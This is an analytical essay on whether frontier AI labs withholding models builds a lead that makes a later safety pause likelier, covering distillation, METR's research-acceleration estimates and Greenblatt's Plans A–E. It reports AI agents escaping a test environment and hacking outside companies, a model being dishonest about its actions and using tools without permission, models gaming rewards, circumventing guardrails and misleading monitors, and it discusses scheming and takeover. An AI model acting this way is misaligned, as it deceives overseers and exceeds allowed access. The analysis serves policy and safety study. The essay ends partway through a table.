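# Withholding AI capabilities to build a lead: whether it makes a later pause more likely, and what motives a lab might have

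## What labs withhold, and what a lead and a pause are

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached. The research group Epoch AI, in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), lists the five largest as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. These companies sell access to their models, but they offer some of their strongest models only to selected customers and keep others inside the company.

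A lab that keeps its best model to itself may pull further ahead of its rivals, and a lab that is far ahead can stop for a while to work on safety without falling behind. If so, withholding models now would make a later pause more likely. How hopeful we should be about this depends partly on why labs withhold models.

### The basic terms

A lab's lead is the time its closest rival would need to reach the lab's present capability, usually measured in months. If lab A has a model in January that lab B will be able to match in July, A has a six-month lead, whether or not it releases the model. Comparisons of released models measure only the gap between products, so a lab with a strong unreleased model may be further ahead than its products suggest. Because a lead is measured in time, it also depends on the rival's speed. If B starts working twice as fast, A's six-month lead shrinks to three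 months, even if nothing changes at A.

A lab spends its lead when it slows or stops capability work while still ahead and uses the time for safety. In the example, A can stop for up to six months before B catches up.

A pause is a temporary stop to training or using more capable models. OpenAI made a small one in July 2026, after its AI agents escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Chief executive Sam Altman said the breach forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, warns that pausing only training runs could create a "software overhang". If researchers keep finding better algorithms during the pause, the unused improvements pile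 up, and capability could jump when training resumes.

Pacing means slowing capability growth without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives the example of a lab that cuts the share of its computing power used for capability research from 64% to 19%, and uses most of what it frees up to serve customers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a different version, in which labs adopt common limits on measured capability. Each lab would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's capability curve and offering to work on shared measures.

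Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra is a recent example of a model that fell short of this. Zeff (2026) reports in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that, in internal tests, the model was not always honest with users about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools even where that might be unsafe.

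Safety compute is the share of a lab's computing power that goes to alignment and other safety research. Anthropic estimated its share at about 6% of its research and development compute for the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This estimate covers only one company and one week, and it probably understates the effort. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reports Anthropic's point that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model. Labs could also easily stretch the category to include other work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundary between capability work and everything else is too fuzzy to measure exactly. They would rather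 count some harmless work as capability work than let companies relabel capability work as something else.

### Five ways to hold a model back

Withholding covers several practices. From the mildest to the most severe, they are:

1. Delayed release. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and dropped the launch in late September. It said it would work instead on the safety of future models, which it expects to be more capable still. The public waits for a successor.
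2. Release with some abilities blocked. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added safeguards that pass questions on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) puts the share of sessions in which this happens at under 5% on average.
3. Access for selected organisations. The same underlying model, with the safeguards lifted in some areas, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers under the name Claude Mythos 5. By November organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for the latest version, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).
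4. Internal use only. Staff work with the model and nobody else does, though the company may show off results. An Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with a research version of Claude that the company has not released.
5. Silence about a model's existence. Outsiders can recognise this only afterwards, if at all.

A lab can use a model in its own research before telling the public what the model can do. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff about how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview. It told the public what the model could do on 7 April, and published the poll in *When AI builds itself* that June.

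A lab can also withhold information about its progress. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The headline conclusions of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) are public, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers can't tell from the redactions whether Anthropic wanted to protect a lead or to avoid speeding up all developers at once.

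All five practices let the lab keep using the model for its own research, so deciding that a model is too dangerous to release may not slow the lab down. In the March poll, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower, but considered the estimate plausible as a rough picture. By August, IT之家 reports, Anthropic classed about 26% of its AI research and development as work that Claude leads, up from less than 1% in February. The far end of that trend, which a lab can move toward at full speed without releasing its best model to customers, is what people in the field call recursive self-improvement: an AI system that can design and build its own successor with no human doing any of the work.

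Not releasing a model does not by itself slow a lab down, so outsiders can infer very little from it about how fast the lab is moving. To slow itself, a lab can refrain from training the next model or delay internal deployment, which means keeping a finished model from its own researchers for a time. Lifland treats such a delay as a separate tool that is hard to check, because an auditor would have to confirm that none of the company's internal workloads run the restricted model and that the company has no computers the auditor doesn't know about.

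### What OpenAI and Anthropic were holding in November 2026

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that both companies have models far more powerful than anything they have released and have struggled to make those models safe enough for the public.

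The sources gave technical reasons. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards for passing tests, has driven much recent progress. It also makes models better at gaming the rewards, including by getting around safety guardrails when that earns a higher score. The most advanced models also write out less of their reasoning, and some have given the people monitoring them a misleading version of it.

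Staff have been arguing over two responses. In the first, the companies would stop releasing future frontier models and use them only internally. In the second, they would stop training new models, which would be a pause. These responses would have nearly opposite effects on the race, though both sound cautious. If a lab keeps a model internal, customers can't use it, but the lab's own research continues with the most capable tools in the world and fewer outsiders watching.

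The companies' replies differ in the same way. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow the pace of model releases, but this statement doesn't cover training or internal use. Anthropic's spokesperson addressed internal use directly, saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility starts in training and that it "may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". As an example, the spokesperson cited delays in a recent model's pretraining (the first stage of training) to allow for more security.

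The sources are anonymous, and Mills doesn't say how many favour each course, so the report is weak evidence about what either company will do. It is better evidence that the stronger models exist. The companies have also published results from such models, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running on unreleased ones. Neither company said in its reply that it was building a lead in order to stop later.

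### The hopeful argument in four claims

That last idea has to come from argument, then. Set out in full, it consists of four claims:

1. Withholding a model lengthens the lab's lead.
2. A lead can pay for useful safety work.
3. A lab that is ahead will choose to stop.
4. The lab's lead does not spoil a pause that others must join.

The claims can fail separately, and some failures are worse than others. If withholding does little for the lead, the main effect is that the public loses access to a good model. If the lead is real but too short for useful safety work, stopping achieves little beyond a few months' delay. If the lab gets its lead and then doesn't stop, the result may be worse than if it had released everything, because the lab alone has the world's most capable system and is still improving it. A lead that frightens rivals away from an agreement does harm even if the lab means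 well.

The fourth claim is there because there are two kinds of pause. In a unilateral pause, one lab stops by itself. It needs nobody's consent, and a longer lead helps because the lab can stop for longer before someone passes it. Anthropic says a single lab could do this immediately, but that it "would change who the front-runner is" and create none of the wider deliberation that is missing. This is a good objection to a pause longer than the lead. But a lab that is eight months ahead and stops for five is still in front when it starts again, provided its rivals haven't sped up or copied its work in the meantime. The remaining question is what the lab did during those five months.

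In a coordinated pause, several labs stop together. Anthropic says this would require well-resourced labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, each able to verify that the others have stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what lifts it and who adjudicates. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a lab that quietly carries on "could inherit the lead". Withholding may make such a pause harder to arrange, because rivals would have to freeze while they were behind, without knowing how far, and trust that the leader had stopped using a model they had never seen.

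Most of the public discussion in 2026 has been about coordinated action. In July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading labs signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary, but did not ask for a pause now (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). Anthropic has said it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since called for a coordinated slowdown.

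According to Axios, the signatories also acknowledged that no lab can ease off alone, because of "intense competitive pressure". Taken at face value, this counts against the third claim, because the people who work at the labs don't expect any of them to stop unilaterally. A defender of the hopeful argument can answer that a big enough lead relieves competitive pressure. The disagreement is about how big the lead would have to be, and whether a lab that had it would feel safe or find a new reason to hurry.

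A lab's motive for withholding hardly matters for the first two claims. A lead gained by withholding for profit is as long as one gained by withholding out of caution, and would allow the same safety work. Motive matters more for the third claim, which concerns a choice. Two labs might each be nine months ahead, with similar unreleased models. One withheld its model because test results alarmed the staff, and the other because it could make more money using the model than selling access to it. The labs would look alike to an outsider until a pause became useful. To pause then, the second lab would have to give up the money it withheld the model to make.

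A company might restrict a model for profit, but also because of scarce computing power, fear of misuse, national security or a wish to win, and it may have more than one of these motives. Employees who spoke to Mills said they fear executives will choose profits over safety. They may be wrong, and a lab that began withholding for money could still become alarmed and pause. A lab that sincerely withheld out of caution might instead decide that its rivals are more reckless and that the responsible choice is to keep going.

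## Whether withholding a model lengthens a lead

Withholding a model lengthens a lab's lead only if it slows the closest rival more than it slows the lab. That depends on what rivals would gain from a release and what the lab loses by not releasing.

### Copying by distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A lab that wants to copy a rival's model this way goes through roughly these steps:

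1. It writes a large set of prompts in the areas where it wants to improve, such as programming problems.
2. It sends them to the stronger model through customer accounts and saves the answers, along with any reasoning the model writes out.
3. It throws away bad answers, for instance code that fails its tests.
4. It trains its own model on the rest. At each word of a saved answer, training nudges the model to give a higher probability to the word the stronger model chose. After enough examples it tends to produce similar answers unaided.
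5. It tests the result, looks for weak spots and sends a new batch of prompts.

A lab that distils a stronger model, training its own model on the stronger one's answers, saves money because the stronger model's developer has already paid for the trial and error behind good answers. Distillation requires querying the stronger model, so keeping that model internal prevents it. Limiting access to selected organisations makes distillation harder, since a copier would be easier to spot among a few vetted customers than among the general public.

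On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling frontier AI models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. *US Agencies Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Extracting Advanced AI Models* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the agencies believe the companies have extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) since at least late 2024. The targets included Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, and the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware, as Associated Press (2026) reported. The agencies also listed which models each company went after and how it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. CyberScoop describes systems that spread millions of requests over different accounts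 and platforms. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the agencies as calling distillation the "critical core" of how these companies develop models.

China rejected the accusation the next day. After the White House made a similar accusation in April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In talks with the US in July, Chinese officials also defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026). Distillation is indeed legal, and labs in many countries use it. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models, and a company that spreads its requests over disguised accounts presumably knows about those restrictions.

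It is much less clear how much distillation has helped China catch up. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents, and found that developers were using the outputs of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways. An unnamed US official said Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Each side has an obvious interest in its answer, and neither estimated the effect in months. Michael Kratsios, a White House science adviser, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If Kratsios is right, distillation has helped Chinese labs less than their test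 scores suggest, and an American lab gains less by preventing it.

A bigger difficulty for the hopeful argument is that a lab's lead depends only on its closest rival. For OpenAI or Anthropic, that rival is probably the other or Google, and the agencies did not accuse any of these three of distilling. If Anthropic is three months ahead of OpenAI and nine months ahead of DeepSeek, and distillation brings DeepSeek to within seven months, Anthropic's lead is still three months. Stopping distillation would matter if several American labs paused together, because the Chinese labs would then be the closest rivals that had not paused.

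### What else a release gives away

A release also shows other labs that a capability is possible, so they can invest in an approach that had seemed too risky. Withholding the model often doesn't prevent this, because labs tend to announce what their private models can do. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have published results from models they haven't released. To keep this information from its rivals, a lab would also have to keep the model's existence secret.

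Rivals can also pick up clues about a lab's methods by using its model. Anyone with an account can time the model's answers, note its price and study how it breaks up a long task. I expect these clues to be worth less than the details labs keep secret whether or not they release a model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the company's redactions to METR's report by saying the details could show other labs how to go faster. Those details concern the research process, and Anthropic could keep them secret while selling the model to everyone.

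A strong product also puts pressure on competitors, because a lab that is losing customers has a reason to hurry its next model and cut testing. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists the worry that a release "would accelerate others" among several possible reasons why Anthropic withheld a model it calls Model 2. But rumours about an unreleased model can also make rivals hurry.

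Finally, rivals can use a released model for their own research. This may be the most valuable thing a release gives them, and its value depends on how much a strong model speeds up research.

### A private model as a research tool

A lab can use its own model to speed up its work whether or not it sells the model. That speed-up is a reason to withhold the model only if withholding keeps the same speed-up from rivals or frees computing power that would otherwise serve customers.

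The best evidence on the size of the speed-up is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed Anthropic staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment but received free tokens from Anthropic. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Brinsa notes that the team relied on records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

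METR's main public measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes this as about as much benchmark progress in one year as in the two years before. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result.

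The estimate is less certain than its confidence interval suggests, because the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When the analysis included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Slow progress at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look steeper.

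METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and that other factors played a large part in late 2025. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) interprets METR's figures as a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone.

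Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and details of possible bottlenecks. METR said it saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration. That claim is important for judging how fast a leading lab could extend its lead, but the public can't verify it.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of progress requires much more than doubling the work of researchers. Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, so their growth rates add up. If compute normally contributes one unit of growth a year and algorithms contribute two, the total is three. Doubling that to six while compute grows as before requires algorithms to contribute five, which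 is 2.5 times their old rate. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra gives a range of 2 to 3 times.

Better algorithms in turn come from researchers' labour and from compute for experiments. In the simple model Cotra uses, the two matter about equally, and research output is proportional to the square root of labour times experiment compute:

research output ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays the same, labour has to grow fourfold to double output and ninefold to triple it. Cotra adjusts for ideas getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and arrives at about tenfold. In informal emoji polls, Anthropic staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. The two numbers are close, but Cotra stresses that the tenfold figure is very uncertain.

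If the speed-up is anywhere near this size, a rival without a comparable model would fall far behind. A leader that kept up twice the old pace for a year, while its rival stayed at the old pace, would add twelve months to its lead.

But the closest rivals have strong internal models too, so a lab can progress faster than its rival and still see its lead shrink when measured in time. Say a lab starts six months ahead, and over the next year it works at 2 times the old pace while its rival works at 1.8 times. The gap in capability grows from 6 to 8.4 months' worth of progress at the old pace. At its new pace, though, the rival can make that much progress in 4.7 months, so the lead has fallen from 6 months to 4.7. The lead in time is the one that matters for a pause, because a pause uses it up. When AI speeds everyone up, that lead gets shorter unless the leader pulls away quickly.

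The speed-up may also level off. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes Anthropic's experience as good evidence against the view that a shortage of compute for experiments would already have prevented a doubling, but still finds it plausible that compute becomes a bottleneck a little later. If it does, a lab would gain less from a better private model and need more money for chips.

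### What withholding costs the lab

Much of a frontier lab's money comes from customers, and Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that more revenue means more money for compute. By Todd's figures, which leave out Google's Gemini, frontier companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. In a market growing that fast, a lab that withholds its best product for half a year could fall far behind in buying chips.

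A lab loses less by withholding a model if it has something else good to sell. Anthropic was holding back stronger models than it sold when it went public in November 2026, in what Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) calls a blockbuster listing. Its investors evidently didn't insist that it release its best model. Investors would probably be less patient with a lab whose public models had fallen behind its competitors'.

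Withholding a model also leaves the lab with fewer users to learn from. Customers try things that employees wouldn't think of, and their complaints show where the model fails. This matters little for programming, which the lab's own staff do all day, but it matters more for medicine, law or running a warehouse, where a few thousand AI researchers are a poor substitute for the public.

Some leaks happen whether or not the lab releases the model. Researchers change jobs and take what they know with them, and California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, generally doesn't enforce agreements not to work for a competitor. Some researchers may also steal secrets. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, Axios reports. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers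 that make up the trained model, gets the model itself, while distillation yields only an imitation. If anything, withholding a model makes it a more attractive target, because nobody can buy access to it.

The closest rival may also have an equally good unreleased model. If so, it would learn very little from the lab's release, and the lab would be giving up sales to protect a lead it doesn't have. This seems plausible for OpenAI and Anthropic, since insiders say that both have models far stronger than their products.

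### Why nobody can measure the lead well

To know its lead, a lab has to compare its best model with its rival's and then work out how long the rival needs to catch up. Even measuring its own model is difficult. Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on AECI, or about a month of progress, according to Mowshowitz. Its lead was much larger on a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, where it scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal work and didn't focus on the general skills that AECI measures. Depending on the test, Anthropic could reasonably call the model a month ahead or several releases ahead.

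Benchmarks are also becoming less useful for measuring improvement. METR noted that Anthropic's are increasingly saturated, meaning that the best models already get nearly everything right, so a large improvement hardly changes the score. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, had to add much harder tasks to METR's own test suite. The best public models now succeed about half the time on checkable tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. Tasks without a checkable answer are harder to score, and models do worse on them. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. Two labs' models could therefore have the same benchmark scores but differ greatly in the judgement that good research needs.

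The lab can't test its rival's unreleased models, and the released ones can be misleading. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise the same rate of progress as before. The acceleration becomes clear only when the internal models are included. A rival with only the public data would have underestimated how fast Anthropic was moving.

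The rival's speed is even harder to know. Anthropic has had trouble establishing its own. In August 2026 it reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the company put its central estimate just under two in an unpublished version that METR read, but thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR later said that the public report understated the acceleration, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

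Asking the staff doesn't settle the matter either. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and found that it gave little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and people are bad at answering such questions accurately. Counting output has problems too. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, and Kwa (2026) concluded from this that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output. That conclusion assumes the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with it.

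If METR, after eleven weeks inside a company, can only say that the company is probably moving at 1.3 to 3 times its old speed, a competitor on the outside can't estimate its speed more precisely. A rival that would have needed six months to catch up at its old speed would need 4.6 months at 1.3 times that speed and 2 months at 3 times. A leader that planned a five-month pause based on its six-month lead would lose that lead before the pause ended in either case.

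### An illustrative calculation

In an example with invented numbers, a lab is 6 months ahead of its closest rival, and both are progressing at the same pace. If the lab releases its new model, the rival gains 2 months by copying it, and the lead falls to 4 months. If the lab withholds the model, the rival gains nothing from it, but lost revenue slows the lab by 10% for a year, so the lead falls by 1.2 months, to 4.8. Withholding gives the lab a lead 0.8 months longer than releasing would, although the lead is still shorter than when it started.

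Small changes to the assumptions can reverse the result. The table counts months at the pace the two labs shared at the start.

| Change to the example | Rival's gain from a release | Lab's loss from withholding | Net gain from withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.2 | +0.8 |
| Copying helps the rival half as much | 1.0 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| Lost revenue slows the lab by 20% | 2.0 | 2.4 | −0.4 |
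| The closest rival learns nothing from the release | 0 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| Computing power freed from customers speeds the lab up by 5% | 2.0 | 0.6 | +1.4 |
| The rival also uses the released model to work 10% faster | 3.2 | 1.2 | +2.0 |

If copying gains the rival 2 months, as originally assumed, withholding the model no longer lengthens the lead once lost revenue slows the lab by about 17% over the year. The same is true if a 10% slowdown lasts longer than 20 months, since the lab loses more ground each month while the rival could have copied the model only once.

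A 10% slowdown is substantial. In Cotra's simple model, a lab's algorithmic research slows by that much only if it loses 19% of its experiment compute. A lab with good older products to sell might lose less, which favours withholding. Withholding helps less when two labs are nearly level and each has a strong private model, because this is close to the table's row where the rival learns nothing from a release. It lengthens a lead most for a lab that is already well ahead of everyone, because its rivals have the most to learn from its model. Even in the table's most favourable case, a year of withholding adds only two months to the lead.

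## What safety work a lead could pay for

How much a lead improves safety depends on how much effort the lab moves to safety work and whether the extra effort produces results. A lab that stops for five months and changes nothing else will restart with the same model and the same problems, and its rivals will be five months closer.

### What changes inside the lab

Suppose a lab has finished a strong internal model and decides to use its lead for safety work. The computing clusters that would have trained the successor run safety experiments. Researchers who were designing the successor look for cases in which the present model deceives users or games its tests, trace this behavior to its cause in training and try to correct it. The lab's AI agents stop writing code for the next training run and work on the same problems, while testers try to break each fix. Security engineers protect the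 model's weights, because a rival that stole them would eliminate the lab's lead.

The lab can't stop all training, because most alignment fixes are changes to training and researchers have to retrain models to test them. It can stop some runs and continue others, as Anthropic had done by early September 2026, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). But allowing some training leaves room for cheating, since capability researchers could carry on much as before as long as nobody started a bigger run. Westover and Sheffield point out that the simplest defence would be to class everything a lab does as capability work and cap the total. The lab then couldn't put its spare compute into safety.

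It is harder to move people to safety work than chips. An engineer who is good at making training runs faster may be poor at detecting deception in models, and may prefer to leave for a competitor that is still advancing capabilities. A lab that multiplied its safety compute tenfold in a week would also have few experiments ready to use it. A lab that seriously meant to use its lead for safety work would train people and prepare projects in advance.

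### How much time different plans assume

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, by Greenblatt (2025) of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorts strategies by the political will they require, meaning how much governments and company leaders would give up for safety. It also includes a Plan E, for a world in which hardly anyone tries to reduce the risk.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | What safety work gets |
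|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, through strong international cooperation | About 10 years of slow, controlled development |
| B | The US government | A lead of 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | A lead of 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company | Some compute, with little support from the company |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing, so the first job is to build political will |

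Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems with aims of their own seize power from humans, at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. He thinks people who want to lower the risk should concentrate on Plans C and D, where a company's staff and leadership make the most difference.

The hopeful argument for withholding applies to Plan C. If withholding adds a couple of months to a lab's lead, it can move the lab up within that plan's range of 2 to 9 months, but the lab needs a government's help to reach Plan B.

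Greenblatt and a co-author have since worked out Plan C in a set of rough notes. They assume that the leading company takes the risk seriously enough to stop for several months, and that a competitor would overtake it within 1 to 12 months. The company then goes through four phases:

1. Preparation. This lasts until AI multiplies the labour going into AI research about threefold. Until then, models are too weak to take over and not yet of great use for safety research.
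2. Mitigation. The company keeps improving its models. It guards against scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing others, and learns how to get good safety research out of models it doesn't fully trust.
3. Pause. The company stops raising general capability once its models could automate AI research, including the safety research. It uses most of its lead to make these models trustworthy and better at safety work, and saves a little for afterwards.
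4. Handoff. The company lets the AI systems manage further AI development. They now have to align their own successors while competitors close in.

If Cotra's very rough estimate of a tenfold increase in research labour is anywhere near right, Anthropic has already left the first phase.

The pause comes late because a month of pausing produces more safety research when AI systems can do most of that research. According to the notes, a company should pause earlier if it can't control its models up to that point, and it can pause earlier if it has an unusually long lead.

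Greenblatt and the co-author say a takeover is arguably the most likely outcome of this plan, because a few months is too short to do the work properly. They also expect real companies to behave less sensibly than the plan recommends. The 2025 plans describe the handoff itself as rapid and potentially "janky".

### What the risk estimates rest on

In a reply to an earlier essay by Amodei, Greenblatt put the chance of a takeover at perhaps 20% if Anthropic had a 3-month lead, which he considers an optimistic case for the company. He thinks the risk would be substantially lower with a lead of 2 or 3 years, used well for safety work, but he gives no figure for that case and doesn't expect it to happen. His overall estimate across all scenarios is around 40%.

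The difference between 40% and 20% shouldn't all be attributed to the lead, because a world in which a fairly careful company leads by three months probably differs from the average world in other ways too. The 20% is also hard to reconcile with the notes on Plan C, which treat takeover as the most likely result of a lead of about that length. Greenblatt reached these numbers by judgement rather than by calculating them from data or a formal model. The reasoning is that automated research could soon produce AI far more capable than people, that today's alignment methods would fail on such systems, and that the main hope is to have weaker AI systems improve the methods in time. Someone who expects slower progress, or expects today's methods to work better on more capable systems, will arrive at a lower number by the same reasoning.

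Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that spending even an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. This claim depends on what researchers can learn from present models, which Amodei calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when models couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them would have taught researchers little about alignment. The models of 2026 do misbehave in ways that researchers can study.

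That is a good reason to think extra time is worth more than it was, but Amodei doesn't estimate how much risk a year would remove. He also runs a company that a slowdown would affect. No single lab is likely to have a lead of a year or two, and Amodei hopes to get that time through coordination, so his claim does little to support one lab stopping by itself for three months.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% of compute, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (a very rapid rise in capability once AI automates AI research) by about a year. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent a takeover, and would use it to put a more durable policy in place. They are less hopeful than Amodei about what a year would achieve. The disagreement is over how quickly alignment researchers can develop methods that work on much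 stronger models, which nobody has measured.

### How labs divide their compute now

Anthropic estimates that safety took about 6% of its research and development compute during one week in July 2026. The estimate is deliberately conservative. According to IT之家, it leaves out work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the compute that runs the company's safety classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests. Anthropic published the figure because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted in Wheatley (2026), *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds that the company would expect its numbers to shift if labs coordinated to slow down.

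News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12%, measures. According to IT之家, it is the share of AI-driven research that goes to safety, which would mean that safety gets a larger share of Anthropic's AI labour than of its total compute. EconoTimes reads it as the share of all research compute that goes to AI-driven work, which would not measure safety work. On either reading, a lab that wanted to use its lead for safety work could still move a lot of compute to it.

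In Larsen and Dean's invented example of a slowdown, capability research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%. The share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%, while safeguard classifiers and research that doesn't advance capability each rise from 4% to 11%. Even in this slowdown, safety research receives only a small part of the compute taken from capability research, so the main benefit would be time.

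In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It said it would dedicate 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the effort over four years. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received close to 20% and that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

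Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the promised compute would have become a smaller share of the company's total, because the promise covered only the compute it had in 2023. OpenAI's spending on compute has grown about threefold a year, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If its computing power grew at the same rate, 20% of the 2023 total would be less than 1% of the total three years later. A useful promise would have to commit a share of the compute the lab has at any given time.

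### Converting months of lead into safety compute

The following example uses invented numbers. A lab is 6 months ahead. It normally puts 10% of its compute into safety, 50% into capability research and 40% into serving customers. When it pauses, it moves all its capability compute to safety, which raises safety's share to 60%. One unit of safety work is the lab's full compute for one month.

| Case | Time available | Safety compute, in months of the lab's full compute |
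|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 6 months | 10% × 6 = 0.6 |
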